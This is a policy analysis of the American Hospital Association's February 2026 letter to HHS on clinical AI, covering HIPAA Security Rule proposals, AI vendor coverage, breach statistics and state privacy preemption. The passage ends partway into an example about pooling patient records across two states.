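# The American Hospital Association's February 2026 letter to HHS on AI in clinical care

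## The letter, the request it answered and the rules it relies on

On February 23, 2026, the American Hospital Association (AHA) sent the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) a letter about artificial intelligence (AI) in clinical care. HHS had asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in treating patients. In its reply, the AHA urged HHS to build AI policy into existing health regulations, drop several rules that in the AHA's view hold AI back, keep clinicians involved when insurers use AI to deny care, and make Medicare payment reflect what AI tools cost.

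Most of the agencies that would have to act on these requests are part of HHS. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance program for older and some disabled Americans, and regulates the private plans within it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A smaller office, ASTP/ONC, handles health technology policy and sets standards for electronic health record software. Its abbreviation joins the title of its head, the Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy, to the office's older name, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology. ASTP/ONC also ran the request that the AHA was answering.

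### The AHA and its members' interest

The AHA is a trade association, which Bloomberg Law's *Insurers, Hospitals Urge HHS to Cut Biden-Era Cyber Rule Updates* describes as a group of nearly 5,000 hospitals and health providers. In *AHA Comments on CMS Interoperability and Prior Authorization Proposed Rule* (2026), the AHA also counts more than 270,000 affiliated physicians and 2 million nurses and other caregivers as "clinician partners." Another 43,000 health care leaders belong to its professional membership groups. The AHA's members are the institutions, which often employ these clinicians, so it writes about clinicians' needs as an organization of hospitals.

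Hospitals buy AI to draft clinical notes, schedule patients and help read scans. They also hold the patient records that developers need to train and test AI, and they answer to HHS for the security of those records. Medicare supplies much of their income. Insurers now use AI to decide whether to pay hospitals' claims.

The requests closely match these interests. The rules the AHA asked HHS to loosen or drop all bind hospitals, some of them along with others, while the stricter rules it asked for would mainly add duties for insurers, software vendors and device makers. This pattern doesn't show that any of the requests is wrong, and hospitals know better than most what compliance costs them, but it is a reason to want evidence from outside the hospital industry as well.

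Hospital finances are part of the background to the February letter. Four months earlier, the AHA had made much the same case to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). In that October letter, the American Hospital Association's *AHA Responds to OSTP Request on AI Policies for Health Care* (2025), the AHA said that nearly 40% of hospitals were losing money and that administration made up more than a quarter of US health spending, or over $1 trillion a year. It blamed the hospitals' financial trouble partly on administrative burdens. The article it cited for the $1 trillion figure is about spending on financial transactions in health care, such as billing and payment. Much of that work arises between hospitals and insurers, so the figure doesn't measure the cost of federal regulation.

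### The HHS request for information

HHS announced its request for information (RFI) on December 19, 2025. An RFI is a public call for comments that an agency issues before it decides whether to propose a rule. The Office of the Deputy Secretary issued this one together with ASTP/ONC, and it appeared on December 23 in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official daily journal (90 FR 60108, tracking number RIN 0955-AA13). The AHA filed its letter on February 23, 2026, the last day for comments.

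HHS assumes in its request that more AI in clinical care is a good thing. In *HHS Wants Your Ideas to Accelerate AI in Clinical Care*, ASTP/ONC summarized the request as "one big question": what would happen if the whole department worked on speeding up adoption? An HHS strategy of December 4 had covered the department's own use of AI, and the request covered everyone else's. HHS wanted to hear from people who build, buy, evaluate and use AI tools, and from patients whose care involves them. It asked for practical experience and for exact citations of any regulation that a commenter wanted changed.

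HHS named three tools it could use: regulation, reimbursement, and research and development. On regulation, it promised a predictable stance "proportionate to any risks presented". It was blunter about reimbursement, meaning what Medicare and other programs pay for. HHS called coverage decisions slow under fee-for-service, the traditional system of paying for each service separately, and complained that covering new inventions rarely lowers net spending. In its press release, it spoke of aligning payment with "efficient, deflationary technologies". The AHA, which wants Medicare to pay more for AI, was therefore writing to a department that hopes AI will reduce spending. On research and development, HHS discussed public investment in bringing AI into care, including partnerships with companies.

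Ten specific questions follow. HHS asked about:

- the biggest barriers to innovation and adoption
- which regulations, payment policies or programs to change
- the legal problems that AI raises when it is not a medical device
- how to evaluate such tools before and after deployment
- how to support private accreditation, certification and testing
- where AI tools have met expectations and where they have fallen short
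- who inside a health care organization decides on adoption
- where better data exchange would help
- what patients and caregivers hope for and worry about
- which research to put first

The question about legal problems matters most for the AHA's argument. In it, HHS wrote that AI in clinical care may "challenge existing governance and accountability structures" and gave liability, indemnification (agreements on who covers a loss), privacy and security as examples.

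None of this binds anyone. When an agency makes a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to the significant ones, and opponents can go to court if it doesn't. An RFI contains no proposal, so commenters have nothing to hold the agency to. HHS said in the notice that it would consider every on-time comment but could not answer them individually. congress.wiki's *Request for Information*, which republishes data from the government's comment site, Regulations.gov, labels the docket "Nonrulemaking". At a public event on June 25, 2026, the department's deputy chief AI officer, Arman Sharma, described the request as "the beginning of our engagement", according to HHS's transcript, *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026). The event did not cover reimbursement.

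Counts of the comments differ by a factor of sixteen. The congress.wiki page gives 447, and the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *HHS Asks the Public* gives nearly 500 by the close of the comment period. In July 2026, the Federal Register's website gave 7,330 as the number of comments received. The site warns that agencies may withhold submissions and that the public may be unable to read a comment until the agency approves it, so the two smaller figures most likely count only the comments HHS had posted publicly. Neither congress.wiki nor Sheppard Mullin explains its count, however, and either figure could instead be a tally made before HHS had finished processing the comments. Agencies also sometimes post a single copy of a form letter sent by thousands of people, so the 7,330 comments may not all be different.

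### What the AHA asked for

The American Hospital Association (AHA) grouped its requests under four headings, which it lists in its own summary as using existing policy frameworks to avoid redundancy, removing regulatory barriers, ensuring safe and effective use, and aligning incentives and infrastructure. AHA president Rick Pollack restated them in an April 3 column, according to *4 priorities to accelerate AI adoption* in Becker's Hospital Review. *AHA urges HHS to align AI rules with existing healthcare regulations*, also in Becker's, and Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* (2026) give more detail.

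The AHA first asks HHS, in general terms, to align new AI policy with existing regulation and to avoid standalone AI rules, because duplicate or overly strict rules could hamper innovation.

The barriers that the AHA wants removed are all rules about health information, and most of them involve HIPAA, the 1996 federal law whose rules govern the privacy and security of such information. Information that HIPAA covers and that identifies a patient is called protected health information. HIPAA regulates "covered entities" directly: health care providers, health plans, and the clearinghouses that process claims data between them. Parts of it also bind "business associates", the firms that handle protected health information on a covered entity's behalf. The AHA made three requests here:

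- It asked HHS to withdraw a 2024 proposal to update HIPAA's Security Rule, and singled out as infeasible a duty to restore systems within 72 hours of a cyberattack.
- It asked for stronger preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, so that hospitals would no longer face a patchwork of state privacy laws.
- It asked for an end to the remaining requirements of 42 CFR Part 2 (Part 2 for short), the federal confidentiality rules that make providers handle substance use disorder treatment records separately.

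HHS can withdraw its own proposal, but the other two requests depend on statutes, and Healthcare Innovation reports that the AHA asked the administration to work with Congress on both. These requests were an odd fit for an RFI about what HHS can do, but the AHA has pressed for stronger preemption for years. AI gave it a new reason, because state laws that impede data sharing also impede training AI on that data.

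The safety requests concern other parties' conduct. When insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a service before they will pay for it, the AHA wants clinicians, and not AI tools alone, to take part in any decision that denies care in part or in full. It also wants more openness about how insurers use algorithms. It asked HHS to hold outside vendors that handle protected health information, including AI developers, to the same privacy and security standards as covered entities. For AI-enabled medical devices, which are FDA-regulated devices or software that use AI for a medical purpose, it asked for post-deployment monitoring standards that vary with risk. Such monitoring checks whether a tool still works as intended after it is in use. The AHA also pointed to transparency standards for certified health IT, which is electronic health record software that meets ASTP/ONC's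 certification criteria.

The AHA argued that Medicare payment does not fully account for the cost of developing, deploying and maintaining AI tools. According to Becker's, it listed as costs the time clinicians spend validating a tool, maintenance, cybersecurity insurance, and software and data storage. It added that better payment for AI should not come at the expense of other medical services. That is a large request because much of Medicare payment works under budget neutrality, which requires CMS to offset higher payment for some services with lower payment for others.

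The fourth heading also covers infrastructure. In Pollack's column, the American Hospital Association says only that investment matters for "provider readiness and patient adoption". The AHA was more specific in its October letter, where it cited federal figures showing that over 22% of rural Americans lacked adequate fixed broadband in 2020, compared with 1.5% of urban Americans, and that over 26% of Medicare beneficiaries had no computer or smartphone at home. It suggested training and possible grants across several federal departments. The broadband figures were five years old when the AHA used them, and they are far more relevant to tools that patients use at home than to software that runs inside a hospital.

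### The October letter and the six existing frameworks

The AHA says its February letter builds on earlier comments to OSTP, to the FDA on measuring how AI-enabled devices perform, and to CMS on paying for AI tools under Medicare's 2026 payment rules. The October letter to OSTP is the most similar. It has nearly the same four headings and contains, almost word for word, a sentence that Pollack quotes from the February letter, about ambient listening (software that follows a visit and drafts the clinical note), chatbots and image-reading algorithms.

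In October the AHA asked the government to keep the Security Rule update but make its requirements voluntary. By February it wanted the whole proposal withdrawn. The February letter also addresses liability and asks that payment for AI not affect other services, neither of which appears in the October letter.

In October, however, the AHA used examples to argue for alignment. It wrote that AI policy touches many subjects that already have their own rules, and listed six.

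| Subject | Existing framework | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | HIPAA | Covered entities and business associates must meet baseline federal standards for protecting health information, including when they use AI |
| Cybersecurity | The cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and HHS's cybersecurity performance goals | Nothing by law; both describe voluntary practices |
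| Premarket testing | FDA regulation of software as a medical device | Makers must test AI-enabled devices for safety and effectiveness and submit the results before sale |
| Transparency | ASTP/ONC's certification rules | Certified health IT must meet transparency requirements for the AI in it |
| Discrimination | Rules of HHS's Office for Civil Rights | Providers, insurers and others that receive federal money must not use AI tools that discriminate |
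| Access to care | CMS rules for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare benefits | AI cannot "act alone" to deny or end services, and the plan must ensure that its tool is accurate and free from bias |

Several of these rules can apply to one product, such as stroke software. Thomas Keane, the physician who heads ASTP/ONC, opened the June event by describing reading brain scans at a Philadelphia hospital with a program that marks suspected strokes and calculates blood flow. The FDA regulates such software as a device, HIPAA protects the scans, and the discrimination rules apply to the hospital that uses the program. If Congress or HHS wrote a separate AI rule with its own provisions on testing, privacy and bias, the hospital and the software maker would have two sets of duties on each subject and would have to work out which one prevails when they differ. Amending an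 existing rule avoids that and leaves enforcement with an agency that already has inspectors, case law and a working relationship with the industry.

This argument is reasonable, but the AHA gave little evidence for it. It warned that separate frameworks "could inadvertently add redundancy and inefficiency" but named no AI rule that had done so. Its evidence of costly overlap concerns state privacy laws. That overlap exists because many governments regulate privacy, and it would remain even if HHS issued no AI rules.

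### Whether AI needs rules of its own

The opposing view starts with OSTP's observation, in the request that the October letter answered, that the existing rules on devices, remote care and patient privacy "were designed around human clinicians and discrete medical device updates". OSTP added that these rules may be hard to apply to diagnostic tools that update continuously, and to making clinical recommendations explainable. Traditional device review relies on a product staying the same between submissions, so that the hospital uses what the FDA examined. If the software keeps changing, the test results describe an earlier version than the one in use.

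The AHA quoted this passage and did not dispute it. It replied that AI policy should not develop "in a vacuum", since so many other rules apply to the same tools. That is true, but it does not address whether those rules fit AI well. OSTP's premise could support writing a separate statute for AI or, as an office gathering ideas for regulatory reform might conclude, setting aside the old rules. The AHA instead asked for changes within the existing rules, and endorsed OSTP's statement that complete deregulation would not deliver the benefits of AI.

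The six frameworks the AHA relies on leave out a good deal, which affects how well its approach works. The FDA reviews devices, and much of the AI that the AHA praises, such as note-taking and scheduling software, is generally not a device. HHS seems to have had this in mind, since it limited its questions on accountability and evaluation methods to AI that is not a medical device. HIPAA governs what happens to patient information but sets no standard for the quality of an algorithm's advice. The rule against relying on AI alone applies to Medicare Advantage plans, but most working-age Americans have other insurance. For cybersecurity, the AHA listed only voluntary frameworks, although HIPAA's Security Rule covers the same subject and is binding.

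The AHA acknowledged one of these gaps in its October letter, writing that certain AI vendors may not meet the definition of either a covered entity or a business associate, and it asked for similarly rigorous standards for them. In the same letter, it argued for overriding state privacy laws and called HIPAA "more than sufficient to protect patient privacy". Both statements can be true only if the claim about HIPAA applies to hospitals and not to the others who end up with the data.

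Congress or the agencies could fill most of these gaps by extending existing rules, as several of the AHA's requests would do, so the gaps do not prove that AI needs a separate code. In practice the AHA is asking for a fair amount of new regulation, but it objects to putting that regulation in a separate code. The drawback of its approach is that responsibility stays divided among several agencies. The frameworks on its list belong to the FDA, CMS, ASTP/ONC, the Office for Civil Rights and NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department and outside HHS's control. A hospital with a question about one tool may need answers from several of them. At the June event, Sharma acknowledged that in government generally, "the right hand doesn't talk to the left hand" too often.

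Liability fits the existing frameworks worst, because none of the six settles who is responsible when an AI tool contributes to a decision that harms a patient. The Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions, a heart specialists' group, told HHS that medicine has always held the licensed clinician responsible, but that this becomes doubtful when the clinician had no part in designing, validating or choosing the tool. The AHA called unclear liability a significant barrier to adoption. According to the February letter, as quoted in Healthcare Innovation, many parties contribute to an AI system and developers may treat parts of it as proprietary. That makes it hard for a hospital to spot a flaw or "model drift", the gradual loss of accuracy as real patients start to differ from the training data. The AHA acknowledged that much of this is a matter for case law and state malpractice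 statutes. It asked HHS to support reasonable standards for developer transparency and post-deployment monitoring, and to give providers a formal way to give input as the department explores the question.

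## Cybersecurity duties of hospitals and of their vendors

On the security of patient records, the AHA asks HHS to withdraw the HIPAA Security Rule update and to hold outside vendors to hospitals' standards. These requests partly conflict, because the update would impose stricter rules on many of those vendors as well as on hospitals.

### The Security Rule and the proposed update

HHS issued HIPAA's Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013. The rule covers electronic protected health information and applies to covered entities, such as hospitals, and to their business associates, such as the firms that host their records. Both must analyze their risks, control who can see records, train staff, keep backups and plan for emergencies.

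The rule gives them considerable flexibility in how they do this. Some of its specifications are "required", while others are "addressable", which means each organization decides whether a measure is reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. Encryption is addressable, so a hospital that decides against it must write down why and adopt an equivalent measure if a reasonable one exists.

HHS issued its proposed update on December 27, 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. The full text is HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). As Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, explain, it would end the distinction between required and addressable specifications and make all of them mandatory. The main changes are these:

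| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Each organization decides whether it is reasonable and appropriate | Mandatory for stored and transmitted records, with limited exceptions |
| Logging in | Organizations must verify who a user is, by a method they choose | Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), with limited exceptions |
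| Inventory | Implied by the duty to analyze risks | A written list of all relevant technology and a map of where records travel, updated at least yearly |
| Software patches | No fixed deadline | 15 days for critical risks and 30 days for high ones |
| Testing | Periodic evaluation | Vulnerability scans every six months; simulated attacks and a compliance audit every year |
| Vendors | Written assurances that the vendor will protect records | The same assurances, plus written proof every year that the vendor has technical safeguards in place |
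| Recovery | Procedures to restore lost data, with no deadline | Written procedures to restore critical systems and data within 72 hours |

HHS asked for comments on AI but proposed no duties specific to it. The update would still affect AI adoption, and could slow it most directly by adding work for every tool. A hospital that bought a note-taking tool, for example, would have to evaluate the change in writing beforehand, add the tool to its inventory, and collect proof of the vendor's safeguards each year. The 72-hour provision, which the AHA singled out, has much less to do with AI.

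HHS argued that the existing HIPAA Security Rule was no longer adequate for the threats organizations faced. According to *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*, HHS's summary page for the proposal, reports of large breaches rose by 102 percent between 2018 and 2023 and the number of people affected by 1,002 percent, mainly because of hacking and ransomware. HHS also said that its investigators kept finding organizations violating the existing rule.

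Another reason was that at least one court had held that a duty to "implement" a safeguard does not mean having it in place throughout an organization. HHS therefore proposed to define "implement" as putting something into effect so that it is in use and works as expected across the whole organization. This definition matters for the 72-hour provision.

HHS estimated that the update would cost about $9.3 billion in the first year, according to the National Law Review. Hospitals would pay only part of that, since the figure covers health plan sponsors and every kind of regulated organization, but it may well be too low. The EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic health record software, reviewed the themes of more than 4,700 public comments in *The Security Snooze Button* (2026). Commenters repeatedly mocked or questioned HHS's estimate that a yearly compliance audit would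 take two hours. The association calculated that the update would require more than 12,700 hours of work from a single software developer, none of which HHS had counted.

Another common complaint was the time allowed for compliance. The rule would take effect after 60 days, and organizations would then have 180 days to comply, about eight months in total. The association asked for at least 18 months for the largest changes, such as adding multi-factor authentication to every piece of technology, because some equipment would need replacing. It also reported that most of the industry agreed the rule needed an update.

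### What the 72-hour provision requires

Under the proposal, a hospital would have to write, and when needed carry out, procedures for restoring its "critical relevant electronic information systems and data within 72 hours of the loss". It would restore its other systems in an order of priority it had set itself. The provision covers fires, natural disasters and system failures as well as cyberattacks.

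In its October letter, the American Hospital Association said that the proposal would require providers to restore their electronic systems and data within 72 hours of an attack. This description omits the word "critical", which narrows the requirement. A hospital could take longer to restore its gift shop's sales system, or even its billing software. But it could hardly delay restoring health records or medication orders, so the narrower scope helps less than it first appears to.

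The AHA also left out the words "written procedures". On a literal reading, the hospital must have a plan, and HHS's fact sheet describes the duty as one to "establish written procedures". But the hospital must also "implement" the plan as needed, and under the proposed definition an implemented plan has to function as expected. If the plan calls for recovery within 72 hours and recovery takes three weeks, HHS could argue that it did not. HHS also did not mention procedures when it asked commenters whether it was reasonable to require organizations to "restore" critical systems in 72 hours or less.

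The AHA overstated which systems the provision covers, but its fear of having to guarantee a result has some basis in the text. A hospital with no plan, or with a plan that could never work, would clearly be in violation. It is unclear whether a hospital that had a good plan but still missed the 72-hour deadline would be. The proposal would require hospitals to test their plans at least every 12 months, which would make it hard to file a plan and then neglect it. HHS could settle the question by stating that a missed deadline is not in itself a violation.

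### A ransomware recovery, hour by hour

The AHA objects to the provision, calling restoration within 72 hours technically infeasible and warning that the deadline could push hospitals to reconnect systems before they have assessed the threat and isolated what the attackers can reach.

Suppose a mid-sized hospital finds its files encrypted at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The usual response starts at once, because the hospital can't use its records. In the first few hours, staff disconnect servers and outside links to stop the attack from spreading. Nurses and doctors switch to paper, and ambulances may have to go elsewhere. By midday the hospital has called its insurer, the FBI and a forensic firm, which copies logs and disks before anyone wipes a machine.

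From about hour 12 to hour 36, investigators work out how the intruders got in, which accounts they control and when they arrived. Investigators need the arrival date to choose a safe backup, because if the intruders had been in the network for nine days, last night's backup may contain their tools. Meanwhile, technicians check whether the backups survived, because ransomware groups often try to destroy them.

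Between hours 36 and 60, the hospital rebuilds the servers that control logins, resets passwords and loads its health record database onto clean machines. In the last 12 hours before the deadline, clinicians check that allergy records and medication orders were restored correctly, and technicians reconnect the pharmacy, the laboratory and enough clean workstations for the wards.

The schedule is possible if the backups are intact and recent, clean equipment is available, and investigators quickly find how the attackers got in. If any of these conditions isn't met, recovery can take days longer. A hospital whose record system runs in an unaffected vendor's data center can recover more easily, but it still needs clean computers and secure logins.

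Real recoveries have taken much longer. According to the hospital systems' own announcements, Kettering Health in Ohio took 13 days to restore the core of its electronic health record after an attack on May 20, 2025, and the University of Vermont Health Network took almost four weeks in 2020. Ascension, one of the country's largest Catholic hospital systems, detected an attack on May 8, 2024 and announced 37 days later, on June 14, that it had restored its health records everywhere. All three delays involved the health record, which any hospital would have to classify as critical.

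These cases are not a fair sample, because long outages at large systems are more likely to make the news than a two-day recovery at a small hospital. None of the three was legally required to prepare to recover within 72 hours. The cases still support the AHA's claim that hospitals today could not reliably meet the deadline after a serious attack. HHS offered little evidence that they could. Its main example of a failed recovery is a large health system that had to shut down services at several locations and struggled to restore them, but HHS did not say how long the restoration took.

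The objection that a legal deadline could cause haste is also plausible. In the hypothetical case, investigators and technicians need the same machines between hours 12 and 60, and managers facing the deadline might cut the investigation short. Restoring an infected backup could then let the attackers back in.

As a safeguard against this, the proposal would require organizations to "eradicate" security incidents, which HHS says includes removing malicious software. A hospital that reconnected an infected system would breach this duty, which lacks the qualifier "to the extent practicable" found in the neighboring duties to limit harm and fix root causes. But HHS did not say which duty takes priority if attackers are still in the hospital's network at hour 72. HHS could allow an exception for emergencies, as it did in its rules on encryption and multi-factor authentication, or start the 72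 hours once the hospital has contained the attack. Hospitals can reduce the conflict themselves by restoring records into a separate, clean network while investigators examine the old one.

Both objections justify rewriting the provision on recovery time, but not withdrawing the other changes, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, which are unrelated to how fast a hospital recovers. HHS had asked anyone who disliked a time limit to suggest a better one.

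### Mandatory and voluntary security

More broadly, the AHA wants the whole proposal dropped because it opposes mandatory cybersecurity requirements for hospitals. In October it objected to rules imposed on hospitals "as if they were at fault for the success of hackers". It prefers voluntary practices, especially HHS's cybersecurity performance goals.

HHS published these goals in January 2024. They are divided into "essential" goals, such as basic training, email security and incident planning, and "enhanced" goals, such as more thorough security testing. Many of the proposed rules closely follow the goals, and HHS identified each match. Both include yearly staff training, tested incident plans and security requirements for vendors. On these items, the AHA and HHS disagree much less about what hospitals should do than about whether the law should require it.

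The argument about fault is weak. A fire code binds a hospital even though an arsonist would be to blame for the fire, because the hospital can install sprinklers. A cyberattack on a hospital also hurts people who had no say in its security budget. When an attack forces a hospital to turn ambulances away, patients wait longer for care and neighboring hospitals have to take them in. A hospital that weighs only its own losses will tend to spend too little on prevention.

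There is also evidence that the flexible approach has left basic measures undone. HHS cited a 2019 survey in which 48 percent of respondents said their organizations had suffered a breach in the previous two years. Of those, 60 percent said the breach could have happened because nobody had applied an available patch. The survey is old and relies on respondents' memory and candor, but it points to a problem that a patching deadline could reduce.

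Voluntary guidance also goes out of date if nobody maintains it. Under a 2015 law, HHS runs the 405(d) program, which develops security practices for health care organizations of all sizes. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) notes that the program had published nothing new since 2024 and had last updated its main guides in 2023. The association supports the program and wants HHS to invest in it.

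The stronger argument against a mandate is its cost. Some small providers have no dedicated security staff, yet the proposal would give them nearly the same duties as a large hospital system and no funds to carry them out. A hospital that is losing money might meet the audit and documentation rules first, because those are easiest for an inspector to check, and put off replacing the old equipment that attackers exploit. The EHR Association suggested concentrating on the systems with the highest risk, which would keep the mandate but lower its cost. That seems more sensible than leaving everything optional.

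### From voluntary rules to withdrawal

In October, the AHA wanted the requirements made voluntary. In December, the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives and more than 100 hospital systems and other provider groups wrote to HHS to demand that the proposal be withdrawn. They offered to work with the Trump administration on a less burdensome approach. The American Academy of Family Physicians (2025), one of the signers, published the letter. By February, the AHA also wanted the proposal withdrawn.

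The practical difference between the AHA's two positions is fairly small, because a regulation made up of voluntary requirements would have about the same effect as the performance goals. HHS can already reward good practice without a mandate, since a 2021 law requires it to consider an organization's recognized security practices when it decides on penalties. Withdrawal would end the proceeding, however, so HHS would need to issue a new proposal if it later wanted binding rules.

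HHS has delayed the proposal but has not withdrawn it or made it voluntary. In its 2026 regulatory agenda, HHS moved the target date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action". LeadingAge explains that agencies use this label when they expect to take no action within 12 months. *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (Clark Hill, 2026) notes that such dates are planning estimates and do not bind the agency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) nevertheless took the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish the rule.

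Paula Stannard, who directs HHS's Office for Civil Rights, has said little in public about her plans. At an industry conference in 2026, she acknowledged concerns about cost but also stressed how much cyberattacks cost the industry. In November 2026, the EHR Association still considered either a final rule or a new proposal possible. Until HHS acts, the 2013 version of the Security Rule stays in force. This gives hospitals much of what they would gain from a withdrawal, at least until mid-2027, but they still have to plan for a rule that HHS may still issue.

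### When HIPAA covers an AI vendor

The AHA's other request is about vendors. Whether HIPAA covers an AI company depends on whom the company works for and what information it handles, not on the kind of technology.

A company that sells hospitals software for recording visits and drafting clinical notes is a business associate, because it receives identifiable patient information to do work for the hospital. It must sign a contract with the hospital that limits what it may do with the information. The Security Rule also applies to it directly, and HHS can penalize it for violations.

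When a patient downloads her records from a hospital and uploads them to a company's public health chatbot to ask what her test results mean, the company is working for her, not the hospital. It is therefore neither a covered entity nor a business associate, and HIPAA does not protect its copy of the records, though the hospital's copy remains protected. A company that sells one product to hospitals and another to consumers can be a business associate for the first product but not for the second.

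Most AI tools that hospitals buy are in the same position as the note-taking software when they use identifiable records. For the vendors of those tools, most of what the AHA is asking for already exists. Its narrower request, about companies outside HIPAA, also appears in its *AHA Statement of Record for Senate HELP Committee Hearing on AI* (2025). The AHA added in the October letter that third parties should be accountable for the data they pull from hospitals.

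More records are likely to move outside HIPAA soon. In November 2026 HHS finalized changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs how organizations use and share patient information. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that providers will have 15 days to give patients access to their records and must transfer records to personal health apps for free. Stannard told Hughes (2026), in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*, that she was "convinced" the rule would improve data sharing and care coordination. Easier access benefits patients, but a copy sent to an app that works only for the patient is not covered by HIPAA. The AHA's concern about such companies is therefore more pressing than it was in February.

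### The breach figures and Change Healthcare

In October, the AHA cited HHS figures to show that vendors are a danger. According to those figures, breaches affected 27 million people in 2020 and 259 million in 2024. The 2024 total equals about three-quarters of the US population, although it can count a person more than once if their data was stolen in more than one breach.

In February 2024, a ransomware group attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes claims and payments between providers and insurers. For weeks, many hospitals and pharmacies could not bill normally. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) calls the attack the largest breach of protected health data in US history. UnitedHealth estimated in January 2025 that the breach affected about 190 million people, and later raised the figure to 192.7 million.

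If the AHA's total includes the January figure, all other breaches in 2024 affected about 69 million people. That is two and a half times the number for 2020, whereas the rise in the AHA's figures is almost tenfold. It is also less than half of the 167 million people affected by large breaches in 2023. The trend since 2020 is bad, but a single catastrophic breach in 2024 makes it look much steeper than it was.

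The attack is also poor evidence for extending HIPAA to new companies, because HIPAA already covered Change. As a clearinghouse, Change was a covered entity, and it was also a business associate of many providers. The attackers got in through a server without multi-factor authentication, according to a news report that the Connecticut Hospital Association (2025) circulated. The current Security Rule does not mention that measure, but the proposed update would require it, with limited exceptions. The attack is therefore an argument for the proposed update, which the AHA wants HHS to withdraw.

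The American Hospital Association's *AHA House Statement*, on HHS's 2025 budget, said that over 95% of the largest health data breaches in 2023, those exposing more than a million records, involved business associates and other non-hospital organizations. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames hospitals for most stolen records, but it can't show how often vendors outside HIPAA lose data. Business associates are covered by HIPAA by definition, and the HHS totals come from reports that covered entities and business associates have to file. Counting records also misses the harm that hospitals are most exposed to, because an attack that closes an emergency department for a week may endanger patients while exposing few records.

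### Rules for vendors outside HIPAA

Companies outside HIPAA are still subject to other regulation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which include breaking a privacy promise and can include careless security. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps to tell users and the FTC when someone obtains users' data without permission. In 2023 the FTC used that rule against GoodRx, a drug discount company that had shared users' health information with advertisers. The FDA considers cybersecurity when it reviews medical devices, whether or not HIPAA covers the maker. Some state privacy laws also apply to health apps.

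These rules set fewer security requirements than HIPAA does. The FTC mostly acts after something has gone wrong, and its notification rule covers only what a company must do after a breach. No general federal rule requires the chatbot company in the example above to name a security official, analyze its risks, train its staff or keep a tested recovery plan.

Equal security standards would impose all of those duties, and would also require companies to control access to records and bind subcontractors by contract. Equal privacy standards would be harder to write. HIPAA lets a hospital share records without asking the patient in order to treat her, get paid or run its operations. A chatbot company has no treatment relationship with its users, and letting it use data for "operations" might give it more freedom than they expect. Lawmakers would have to decide separately whether the company could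 train its models on what people upload.

HHS could not extend HIPAA to companies that work only for consumers without another statute. Congress decided which organizations HIPAA covers, and it made business associates directly liable in a 2009 law that HHS carried out with its 2013 revision of the HIPAA rules. The FTC could use its own powers to write more detailed security rules for consumer companies, though its procedure for such rules is slow. Hospitals can demand strict security from any vendor they hire, but they have no contract with the developer of an app that a patient chooses herself.

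HHS has far more power over vendors that are already business associates. A hospital must get a written promise from each of these vendors to protect records, but nobody has to check that the vendor keeps it. Under the proposed update, a qualified person would have to examine the vendor's systems every year, and someone with authority at the vendor would have to certify the result. A vendor that activated its emergency plan would also have to tell the hospital within 24 hours, which DLA Piper (2025) called one of the strictest reporting deadlines in US law. Hospitals with hundreds of vendors may dread collecting the paperwork, but they would learn much sooner when a vendor had an emergency.

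The AHA could have asked HHS to keep these vendor provisions and drop or soften the rest. If HHS instead withdrew the proposal and Congress extended HIPAA to every AI company that holds patient records, those companies would be subject to the 2013 version of the Security Rule. That version lets them decide whether encryption is reasonable and does not mention multi-factor authentication.

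## State privacy laws and substance use treatment records

The American Hospital Association's remaining requests about health information are for Congress to let HIPAA override stricter state privacy laws and to end the special federal rules for substance use treatment records. For both, it argues that because "data drives algorithm validity", as it wrote in the October letter, laws that restrict access to records also weaken the AI tools hospitals could build from them.

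This is correct as a general point. A model trained only on one state's patients, or on records that omit addiction treatment, may work badly for the people left out. It is harder to establish whether these particular laws have had that effect.

### Which state laws HIPAA overrides

HIPAA overrides a state law only when the two conflict. The eCFR's *Preemption of State Law* defines a state law as "contrary" to HIPAA if an organization could not comply with both, or if the state law obstructs HIPAA's purposes. Even a contrary law still applies if it concerns the privacy of health information and is "more stringent" than HIPAA's Privacy Rule. A state law can qualify by forbidding a disclosure that HIPAA allows or by giving patients greater access to their own records. HHS's *How do I know if a state law is "more stringent"* gives the example of a state law that entitles patients to copies of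 their records sooner than HIPAA does.

Most stricter state laws don't depend on this exception. HIPAA permits hospitals to share records far more often than it requires them to, so a hospital that shares less because its state requires consent breaks no federal rule. HHS calls a state law that is both stricter than HIPAA and contrary to it an "unusual case".

If Congress only deleted the exception, many state consent laws would probably stay in force because they don't conflict with HIPAA. To enact the full preemption the AHA requests, Congress would have to declare that federal law replaces state health privacy law and decide how much of it to replace.

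HHS can't do this alone because the exception is based on section 264(c) of the HIPAA statute. The department explained this legal basis in commentary available in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*, a law firm's copy of the rules. HHS has said it will not determine which state laws are more stringent, so each hospital's lawyers have to compare the laws themselves.

### Pooling records in Minnesota and Wisconsin

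Suppose a hospital system in Minnesota and Wisconsin wants to pool identifiable records from both states to train a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The developers work for the system's Wisconsin affiliate.

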